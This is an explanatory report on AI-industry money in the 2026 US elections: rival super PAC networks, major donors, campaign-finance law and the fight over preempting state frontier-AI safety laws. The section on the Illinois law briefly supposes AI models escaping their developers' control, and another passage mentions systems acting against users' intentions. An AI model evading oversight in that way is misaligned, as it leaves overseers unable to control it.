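# AI industry money in the 2026 US elections

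## What Bloomberg reported, and how outside money works in US elections

In 2026 the artificial intelligence industry became a major spender in US elections for the first time. Investors, executives, companies and engineers paid for political groups that backed or attacked candidates for Congress and state office. They disagreed about how demanding the rules on AI should be and whether Washington or the states should write them. Both sides accepted some regulation. The lighter-rules groups, the largest of which was a network called Leading the Future, wanted one light national standard. The stricter-rules groups, most of them in a network called Public First, wanted tougher safeguards. Democrats won Congress on election day, 3 November, and most of the bets that AI groups had placed on close contests lost.

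Four months earlier, in late June, while the money was still coming in, Bloomberg reporters Birnbaum and Allison (2026) wrote in *AI is already reshaping U.S. politics at every level* that AI was one of the biggest financial forces in the year's elections. They identified the leading donors as Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They reported that these donors wanted more members of Congress who favoured looser government oversight of AI.

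The article reports that the industry had pledged $275 million toward federal and state races and had already spent $44.5 million on federal primaries. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes promises for state races and the second covers only money spent on federal ones. Some of the promises were also tentative. The Innovation Council, a group backed by the investor and former Trump adviser David Sacks, intended to spend up to $100 million but had not yet spent anything on races. Birnbaum and Allison don't break down the $275 million. If it includes the council's full $100 million, more than a third of the total would come from a group that had not yet spent on any race.

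The article's opening emphasis on billionaires who want looser rules also fits only one of the two camps. Further down, it reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the stricter-rules network. In a Democratic primary in Manhattan, the side favouring stricter rules outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin to help Alex Bores, a state legislator who had championed AI safety rules, but he lost.

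Birnbaum and Allison's other main claim was that the spending had run into growing resentment of AI among voters of both parties. People blamed data centers, the large computing sites used to train and run AI models, for higher electricity bills, and they feared for their jobs. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup that they opposed new AI data centers. The claim of resentment is well supported, but the article's figure for electricity bills should be treated with caution. The article says bills rose by up to 267%, but later describes wholesale power prices that more than tripled in some areas, and the wholesale price is only one part of what a household pays.

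### What was at stake, and what a donor may give

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. In 2026 voters were choosing all 435 members of the House of Representatives and, as DL News noted, 33 of the 100 senators, plus a few in special elections. President Trump's Republicans held both chambers. Birnbaum and Allison wrote that losing them would expose Trump to a third impeachment effort and a wide range of investigations. AI donors had a narrower aim, which was to win the votes that would decide whether a national AI law passed and what it contained.

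In most states, each party's voters pick a nominee in a primary, and the nominees face each other in the general election in November. A few states, including California, put all the candidates on one primary ballot. Many districts are safe seats, which lean so heavily to one party that the primary effectively decides who wins. Turnout in primaries is low, so a few million dollars of advertising can reach a large share of the people who will vote. A race is competitive if forecasters rate it Toss-up or Lean, or if it is a primary with close polls.

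Federal law keeps direct gifts to candidates small. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects campaign finance reports and enforces the rules. Its *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists a limit of $3,500 from an individual to a candidate per election. The primary and the general count separately, so one person can give $7,000 to a candidate who runs in both. Corporations may not give to candidates. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent over $8 million against Bores. About 2,300 people would have had to give the maximum directly to a rival's primary campaign to match that amount.

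Donors can get around the ceiling by giving to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Ads it buys under these rules are independent expenditures, which it must report to the FEC. Super PACs exist because of two court decisions issued nine weeks apart in 2010.

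Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it on demand shortly before the 2008 primaries. The law then barred corporations from using their general funds for that kind of election message. On 21 January 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the ban. According to the FEC's summary of the case, the decision rested on the finding that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption." Preventing corruption had justified caps on gifts to candidates. Without that justification, the Court saw no ground for restricting independent spending by companies. The justices upheld the disclosure rules and left in place the ban on corporate gifts to candidates.

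The second ruling concerned donations to groups that spend independently. SpeechNow was a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for election advertising, but the law capped what each could give to such a committee at $5,000 a year. A trial judge refused to suspend the cap, worried that nominally independent groups could be used to sell access to politicians. On 26 March 2010 a federal appeals court disagreed. According to the FEC's account, the court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a donation to a group that does nothing else. The ruling removed the cap for all such groups, but they still had to register and name their donors.

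Super PACs can take unlimited money from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, but the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* says they cannot accept it from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* says they can spend unlimited amounts only if they do so independently of any candidate or party.

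People have long argued about both rulings over how much that condition achieves, since a candidate can make their position clear without talking to a super PAC. Jesse Jackson Jr., who was running for a House seat in Chicago, published an op-ed in January 2026 praising AI as potentially life-saving for caregivers. Leading the Future's Democratic arm then spent over $1.4 million supporting him, and he lost. Nothing in that sequence breaks a rule or shows that the op-ed brought the money, but it does show how little private contact the arrangement needs.

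Donors who want to stay anonymous can instead give to a political nonprofit, organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. In *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, published by the Congressional Research Service, Chung (2024) explains that these groups may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as campaigning is not their primary activity. They report large donors to the tax authorities, but the donors' names are generally not made public. A nonprofit can also give money to a super PAC. The super PAC then names the nonprofit as its donor, and the original donors may never be disclosed. Public First Action and the Innovation Council are both political nonprofits. At least one of Public First Action's backers is publicly known, but the Innovation Council does not have to name any of its donors.

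The law changed again within days of the Bloomberg article. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). The ruling did not change the rules for super PACs. But the Court repeated that the only legitimate reason to restrict campaign finance is to prevent corruption, in the narrow sense of trading money for official acts, which gave little reason to expect that judges would soon restrict super PACs.

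### The model the AI groups copied

All of this had been legal for more than a decade before cryptocurrency companies became the first technology industry to make full use of it, in 2024. They did so through Fairshake, a super PAC that registered with the FEC in March 2023 and had two sister committees, Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats. Most of Fairshake's money came from three sources, according to the *FairShake* page of Follow the Crypto, a tracker that the researcher Molly White built from FEC filings. The crypto exchange Coinbase gave $46.5 million, the payments company Ripple gave $45 million, and $44 million came from Andreessen Horowitz, half from each of its co-founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

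The Washington Times (2024) described the network's spending as more about boosting the crypto industry's allies and ousting its foes than about deciding which party controlled either chamber of Congress. The network spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Ruben Gallego of Arizona, win Senate seats, and it backed House members from both parties. It also spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in California and lost in the primary. According to *Fairshake*, a profile on FactCheck.org, the group reportedly opposed Porter because it saw her as a likely ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of crypto.

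The biggest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The network spent about $40 million to help elect his Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, a car dealer and blockchain entrepreneur. Moreno won, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto’s Millions Yield Win as Moreno Takes Ohio Senate Race* (2024) called the result a major win for the industry. It is harder to say how much the money contributed. Republicans won a Senate majority in the same election, and the network also spent nearly $4 million on Dan Helmer, who lost a Virginia House primary. But senators deciding how to vote on a crypto bill did not need proof that the money had defeated Brown to see the risk of opposing the industry.

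Viewers of the ads would hardly have known that crypto was involved. Axios' *No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* (2024) found spots about border security for Slotkin, military service for Gallego, and rural internet for a North Carolina congressman. Few people choose a senator based on digital-asset law, so the network probably paid for whatever message might help its candidate win, expecting the candidate to know who had helped.

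Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with $100 million, hoped to repeat Fairshake's success. Andreessen Horowitz was a main funder of both groups, and Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, was also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake. Unlike Fairshake, which had no anti-crypto fund of comparable size against it in 2024, the AI donors soon faced a rival network with millions of dollars.

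### Why the crypto totals differ

Bloomberg compared the AI pledges with the $133 million that the crypto industry spent in 2024. Other sources' figures for the same campaign range from $119 million to $260 million, mostly because they count different things.

The $133 million is money spent on races. The FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025) lists independent expenditures of $40.7 million by Fairshake, $57.8 million by Defend American Jobs and $34.5 million by Protect Progress, a total of $133.0 million. The amount raised is larger. Follow the Crypto reported that crypto committees raised more than $175 million for the 2024 elections, and the FEC table lists receipts of $260.1 million for Fairshake alone. The FEC figure is higher partly because it runs to the end of December 2024, so it includes contributions that arrived after the vote and were meant for 2026. By then, Coinbase had committed $25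 million for the 2026 elections, and Andreessen Horowitz more than $23 million.

Adding up the receipts of all three committees overstates the total, because Fairshake passed $64 million to the other two and that money is counted twice. White corrected an early total from $203 million to $187 million for this reason in *Follow the Crypto*, the article that introduced the tracker. The low figure comes from Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending*, which counted $119 million in contributions from crypto corporations. That figure excludes individual donors but includes corporate gifts to groups outside the Fairshake network, such as the main Republican Senate super PAC.

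The FEC (2025) put all independent expenditures in the 2023–24 cycle at $4.43 billion. Crypto money made up only 3% of that total, but it had influence because it was concentrated, with almost a third going to Ohio.

The same distinctions undercut Bloomberg's comparison of what AI donors had promised with what crypto donors had spent. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that by the morning of election day, AI super PACs from both camps had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, not counting state races. On federal contests, the AI groups had spent about 60% of what crypto had spent two years before.

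### Timeline, August 2025 to November 2026

- **August 2025.** Leading the Future launches with $100 million behind it and plans to begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.
- **13 February 2026.** Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reports that Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and other technology leaders have put $50 million into the super PAC.
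- **May 2026.** Semafor, citing The New York Times, names Andreessen Horowitz as the largest donor in the midterms so far.
- **Late June 2026.** Bores loses the Manhattan primary, and Bloomberg publishes Birnbaum and Allison's article the same week.
- **30 June 2026.** The Supreme Court ends the limits on coordinated spending by parties.
- **29 October 2026.** Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that AI super PACs are changing tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties.
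- **3 November 2026.** Election day. Democrats win Congress.
- **5 November 2026.** Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed also lost.

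## The laws the donors hoped to shape

The AI donors and their opponents fought hardest over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. By 2026 several states had written safety rules for AI developers, and Congress had not. If Congress barred the states from regulating AI and passed few rules of its own, developers would face few rules written for AI anywhere in the country. If Congress did nothing, they would have to follow each state's rules. Both camps could accept a national law, but they disagreed about whether it should be a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which sets a minimum that states can add to.

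### What the state laws require

The dispute centered on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Alex Bores, the Manhattan candidate, wrote the New York law. The governors of California and New York signed theirs in late 2025. The Illinois senate passed its bill 52–5 on 21 May 2026, and the house passed it 110–0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

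All three laws follow one template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover "frontier" models, defined as those trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws don't cover businesses that only use someone else's model in their products.

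The laws address extreme risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover higher electricity bills or lost jobs, two common complaints among voters.

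The laws mainly require companies to publish a safety plan, or "frontier AI framework," which Brookings calls the core requirement of the California law. A company must explain in the plan how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must then follow the plan. It also has to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The laws differ mainly in deadlines, audits and fines.

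| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | None in the final law | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

This section takes its deadlines and most of its fines from Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the state laws with a federal proposal. Sources disagree on whether New York requires an audit. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that New York requires one audit when a company first grows large enough to qualify. But the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) finds nothing like Illinois's audit requirement in either of the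 other states. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that New York legislators initially passed an audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence.

Under Illinois's audit rules, neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own plan, and that plan could be weak. Scott Wisor, whose group Secure AI helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the evaluator could confirm every step and the model might still be risky to release. The trade group TechNet objected to the audit rules, telling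 legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. OpenAI did so even while Brockman was helping to fund Leading the Future. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois committee that the company still preferred federal leadership, but that Illinois, California and New York could together create a "de facto national direction of travel." Illinois legislators estimate that the three states hold about 40% of the US AI market. A company is unlikely to write one safety plan for them and another for the rest of the country.

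The Illinois law also lets the state designate federal rules on incident reporting and audits if they are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer that follows the designated rules then complies with the state's requirements too. The same law bars cities and counties in Illinois from regulating AI. The legislature opposed federal preemption of state laws, but it preempted local ones for much the same reason, to keep the rules uniform.

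### Attempts to override the states

In 2025, Congress came close to preempting most state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a ten-year moratorium to that summer's budget bill (Alvarez, 2025). It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI, but not laws that promoted it. The Institute for Law & AI describes what the moratorium would have put in place of the state laws as "essentially nothing." Negotiators cut the period to five years, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Leading the Future launched the following month.

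Republican leaders tried again in November to block state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new language. They considered adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard." Some Republicans wanted to let states keep laws that protected children or prevented fraud. The attempt failed, according to the headline *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

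On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant program.

The order could put pressure on states, but it couldn't repeal their laws. The most persistent critic on this point was Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he said the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right about the basic rule, which is that state law gives way to federal law, not to a president's wish for a federal standard. The task force would have to persuade judges that a particular state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with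 an existing federal statute.

The White House released a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It argued that states should not regulate AI development at all, because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would have kept their general laws against fraud, their laws protecting children and consumers, and control over data center zoning and their own use of AI in policing and schools, according to Biometric Update. The administration asked Congress to enact the framework by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released her own 291-page draft around the same time.

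Federal agencies kept looking for a way to act without Congress. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law. By late November no court had settled the question. By then, Colorado's legislators had replaced their act with a weaker one that relied mostly on notices to the public. They did so while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still pending, and the lawsuits may have contributed to the change.

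The pressure had little visible effect elsewhere. Six months after Trump's warning, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois passed its law with only five votes against it in either chamber.

### The case each camp made

Leading the Future based its case on cost and competition. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto argued that a patchwork of state rules would "slow us in the race against China," according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article. The argument is reasonable in general, because a company that has to track dozens of different laws spends money on lawyers that it could have spent on engineers. The burden is heaviest for small companies, and it grows as states pass new laws, each of which can add another definition or deadline.

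The patchwork complaint is weaker against the three laws that caused most of the fight. They apply only to companies with large revenues, share most of their definitions, and mostly require documents. In Illinois, a company can meet the duty to report on a new model through its system card, the long technical document that big developers already publish at release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. Rules of that kind seem unlikely to make the United States lose its lead over China. The complaint applies better to a law like California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data.

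Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's advocacy arm, Build American AI, confirmed to TechCrunch that the group supported preempting state AI laws even without new federal consumer protections written for AI. He considered existing laws on fraud and product liability sufficient and thought courts could deal with harms after they occurred. This position was close to the moratorium that 99 senators had rejected.

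Leamer's approach has some merit where harms are ordinary. If a chatbot gives bad financial advice, the customer can sue, and the company doesn't need permission for every product. Lawsuits work much less well for the disasters the state laws describe. A court can't compensate people who have died, and the damage could exceed what even a rich company can pay. A victim who did sue would also need to know what the developer found in its tests, and the state laws make companies disclose some of that.

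The groups that wanted stricter rules based their position on the gap in federal law. Public First opposed preemption unless federal safeguards came with it. Anthropic, which funded Public First Action, backed the Illinois law and sent representatives to the signing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an allied advocacy group, shared the concern. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it praised parts of a federal bill but objected to its override of state safeguards. The groups' position was strong for most of the campaign because the three state laws were the country's main binding rules on catastrophic AI risk, and Congress had nothing comparable ready to replace them.

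There is, however, a good argument for federal rules, and it is partly about democracy. If three states with about a fifth of the population set the terms for everyone, people in Texas or Florida live under AI rules made by legislators they can't vote out. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and technical staff that no state can match. Waiting for the perfect federal law could mean getting none. In an August 2026 op-ed in Fortune, supporters of federal safety rules warned that the dispute over preemption could sink legislation the country needed regardless.

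On 2 June, OpenAI published a proposal it called "reverse federalism," under which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026). That would give companies one set of rules and keep most of what the states had won. It would also suit OpenAI, because it would fix the rules at roughly the level that the largest developers had already agreed to.

Child safety divided people much less. The White House framework and the main House bill both left states free to protect children, and Americans for Responsible Innovation listed protecting children from dangerous models among its top priorities. The agreement easily covers state laws on how companies offer chatbots to teenagers, but a law requiring companies to train their models differently looks like regulation of AI development, which the White House wanted to take away from the states.

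### The compromise bills and the election

In early June, two House members tried to trade preemption for safeguards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted more oversight of AI companies. Most of the safety rules in their draft, the Great American AI Act, came from the states, and the draft added regular checks by licensed outside auditors. In return, it would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people sold and used AI.

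The laws the draft would override include AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images and video, according to a fact sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter," according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI advised against passing the draft as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

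Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction. Their new bill, the FRONTIER Act, arrived in the House on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sorts developers into tiers:

- Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents.
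- Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a public safety plan and an annual audit.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to keep a licensed outside organization on hand to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

The third duty goes further than Illinois law. The outside organization would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, while the Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the rules. The secretary of commerce could also restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. Fines for defying such an order would run to $10 million per violation per day. The objection that Washington had nothing to offer in exchange no longer holds against this bill.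 Americans for Responsible Innovation conceded that the bill improved on the draft, but pointed out that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The preemption clause was narrower too. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office cited the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether it would override laws already in force. Rules on how businesses use AI and laws protecting minors would survive. The bill would do little for a company that mainly disliked the patchwork of state laws, because it would override three that already resemble one another and leave alone the rules on AI's many uses, where the states have less of a common model.

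None of this became law before the election. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Republicans could not expect to pass preemption alone, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that overriding the states would take support from both parties even with all three branches of government involved.

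The Democratic victory changed who would set the terms. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that called for "floor preemption," under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. This is close to what the stricter-rules camp wanted and far from the single national standard that Leading the Future sought. Whoever drafts the final text would also have to settle how to judge mixed cases, such as a state law with a shorter reporting deadline but weaker audits.

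In early December 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. The executive order was still in force, and lawsuits were still a threat. Unless the FRONTIER Act passed before the old Congress ended in early January, it would lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Any new version would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and his administration had asked for a light national standard, not a floor. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers will need a disclosure statement on file with the state to operate a frontier model there.

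## Who gave, and how much was pledged, raised and spent

Four people gave $75 million of the about $75.8 million that Leading the Future's super PACs had reported raising from outside donors for their campaign for a light national standard. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Most of the donors who paid for Public First's election work are unknown.

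The table lists the largest gifts with a public date. The super PAC entries come from *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of Citation Needed's Tech Influence Watch, which Molly White builds from FEC filings. Anthropic announced its own gifts.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each |
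| 12 September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway, technology investor | Leading the Future network | $500,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action (nonprofit) | $20 million |
| 4 May 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First PAC | $1 million |
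| 8–11 June 2026 | Four Anthropic employees | Public First PAC | $2.15 million in all |
| 21 July 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action (nonprofit) | $20 million |

### Leading the Future's donors

The $25 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave in February came as one transfer from A16Z Capital Management, one of their venture capital firm's companies. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists the full amount under the company's name and another $12.5 million under each founder's. Some counts therefore treat it as corporate money and others as personal giving, and adding all three entries counts the money twice, for a total of $50 million.

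NOTUS reported that the super PAC also named Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity among its main donors. Together they can have given the network's super PACs at most about $350,000, the amount left after the $75 million and Conway's $500,000. They may have given more to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, whose donors aren't public.

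The donors include supporters of both parties. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes Conway as a Democratic donor who supported Kamala Harris in 2024, while Lonsdale has given to Republican groups, including $1 million to Elon Musk's super PAC. The Brockmans had no history of political giving near this scale.

Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told The New York Times that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but the couple never gave it. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation Brockman sent to OpenAI staff in June. "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company," he wrote, adding that the super PAC had become a distraction and that he had no plans to give more. The Times published the message on 30 September,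 so for three months anyone relying on the group's public statements would have counted $25 million that the couple had privately decided not to give.

Brockman had described his gift as personal, but some OpenAI employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Ten days before his message, OpenAI published a post saying that "no outside political group" spoke for it. In a May interview, he said he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC backed by technology workers, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for his reversal. That fits what he told staff, although the reason he gave was the effect on the company, not a change of mind about AI rules.

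When Leading the Future launched, it said it would oppose what it considered unnecessary regulation and back "policies that unlock the transformative and economic benefits of AI," according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025). Alex Bores, the Manhattan candidate the network spent most to defeat, told NOTUS for *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that $100 million was a venture capital investment for these donors, because the returns could be trillions. Investors in AI companies can sincerely believe that lighter rules are good for the country and also expect to profit from them, so the donations alone don't show which motive drove them.

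### The donors who wanted stricter rules

Anthropic is also suspected of self-interest. According to White's tracker, critics suggest that the rules it supports would benefit its business. A law requiring companies to test their models and publish safety plans would be less of a burden for a company that already does both than for a competitor that does neither. But when it announced its second gift, Anthropic (2026) also called for governments to have a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm, and officials could use that power against Anthropic's own products.

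Anthropic's stated reasons shifted a little between the two gifts. In February, it wrote about AI-assisted cyberattacks, future weapons and systems that act against their users' intentions (Anthropic, 2026). By July, it could point to its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. It argued that transparency rules alone were no longer enough.

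Both gifts were for public education and policy work only. Under their terms, Public First Action can't use the money to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. Early coverage missed this restriction, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated the $20 million gift as competing with Leading the Future's election fund.

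The restriction matters less than it might seem to. If Anthropic pays for Public First Action's staff, research and issue advertising, the nonprofit can send more of its unrestricted money to its super PACs. The $40 million therefore doesn't belong in an election total, but it may still have affected the elections.

Public First's three super PACs had spent $23.3 million on 14 federal races by 22 October. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that little of that came from named donors. Public First PAC, the lead committee, had raised $4.91 million by the end of September. The nonprofit gave $1 million of this, and almost all the rest came from Amodei and people who work on AI. Peter Lofgren, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gave $999,900, and three colleagues, Shauna Kravec, Jan Leike and Nicholas Joseph, gave between $250,000 and $500,000 each. Michael Cohen of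 the University of California gave $500,000, a Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000, and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000.

The four large gifts from Anthropic staff arrived within four days in June, during the last weeks of Bores's primary. On 12 June, the day after the last gift, Public First PAC sent $2 million to the network's Democratic arm, which was spending heavily to help Bores.

Gifts from named individuals, including smaller ones to the two party arms, account for perhaps a fifth of what the network spent. Most of the rest must have come from the nonprofit Public First Action. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that the nonprofit had sent nearly $10 million to the Democratic arm in the second quarter alone. If the nonprofit kept to the terms, that money came from donors other than Anthropic. Nobody outside the organization can say who those donors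 are, even though the network wants AI companies to be more transparent.

Public First Action announced on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so at least $60 million came from people or companies the public can't identify. The nonprofit's organizers attributed the late surge to anger at super PACs that attacked candidates who favored AI regulation. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the group, said its aim was that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards."

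Anthropic's second gift would have brought the nonprofit's total above $100 million. Counting everything each side says it raised, the funding gap was therefore far smaller than the gap between their super PACs. The usual description of a well-funded industry network facing a much poorer opponent is accurate only for the super PACs.

### From $275 million to $79 million

Published totals for AI money differ by a factor of more than three, and timing alone does not explain the gap. The higher totals, in Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), come from advocacy groups that want to limit the industry's influence, and they count more than federal super PACs. Two lower figures are based on Tech Influence Watch, one from November that White published herself and one from August that appears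 in Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). Leading the Future's own announcements also give different numbers from its FEC filings. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported the filings for 2025, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported the group's claim the following spring.

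| As of | Amount | Kind of total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $125 million | Raised, by the group's own count | Leading the Future, its super PACs and nonprofits | NOTUS |
| 31 December 2025 | $50.8 million | Raised, by FEC filings | Leading the Future's super PACs | Bloomberg Government |
| April 2026 | Over $140 million | Raised, by the group's own count | Leading the Future and affiliates | Axios |
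| 12 June 2026 | Over $237 million | Raised | 17 groups | Tech Oversight Project |
| Late June 2026 | $275 million | Pledged | Federal and state races | Birnbaum and Allison |
| Mid-August 2026 | $107 million | Raised | AI-focused PACs | Jenkins |
| Mid-August 2026 | $55.5 million | Spent | Federal races, AI-focused PACs | Jenkins |
| 29 September 2026 | Over $180 million | Given | AI companies and their leaders, to super PACs and nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |
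| 3 November 2026 | $79 million | Spent | 68 House and Senate seats, AI super PACs of both camps | White |

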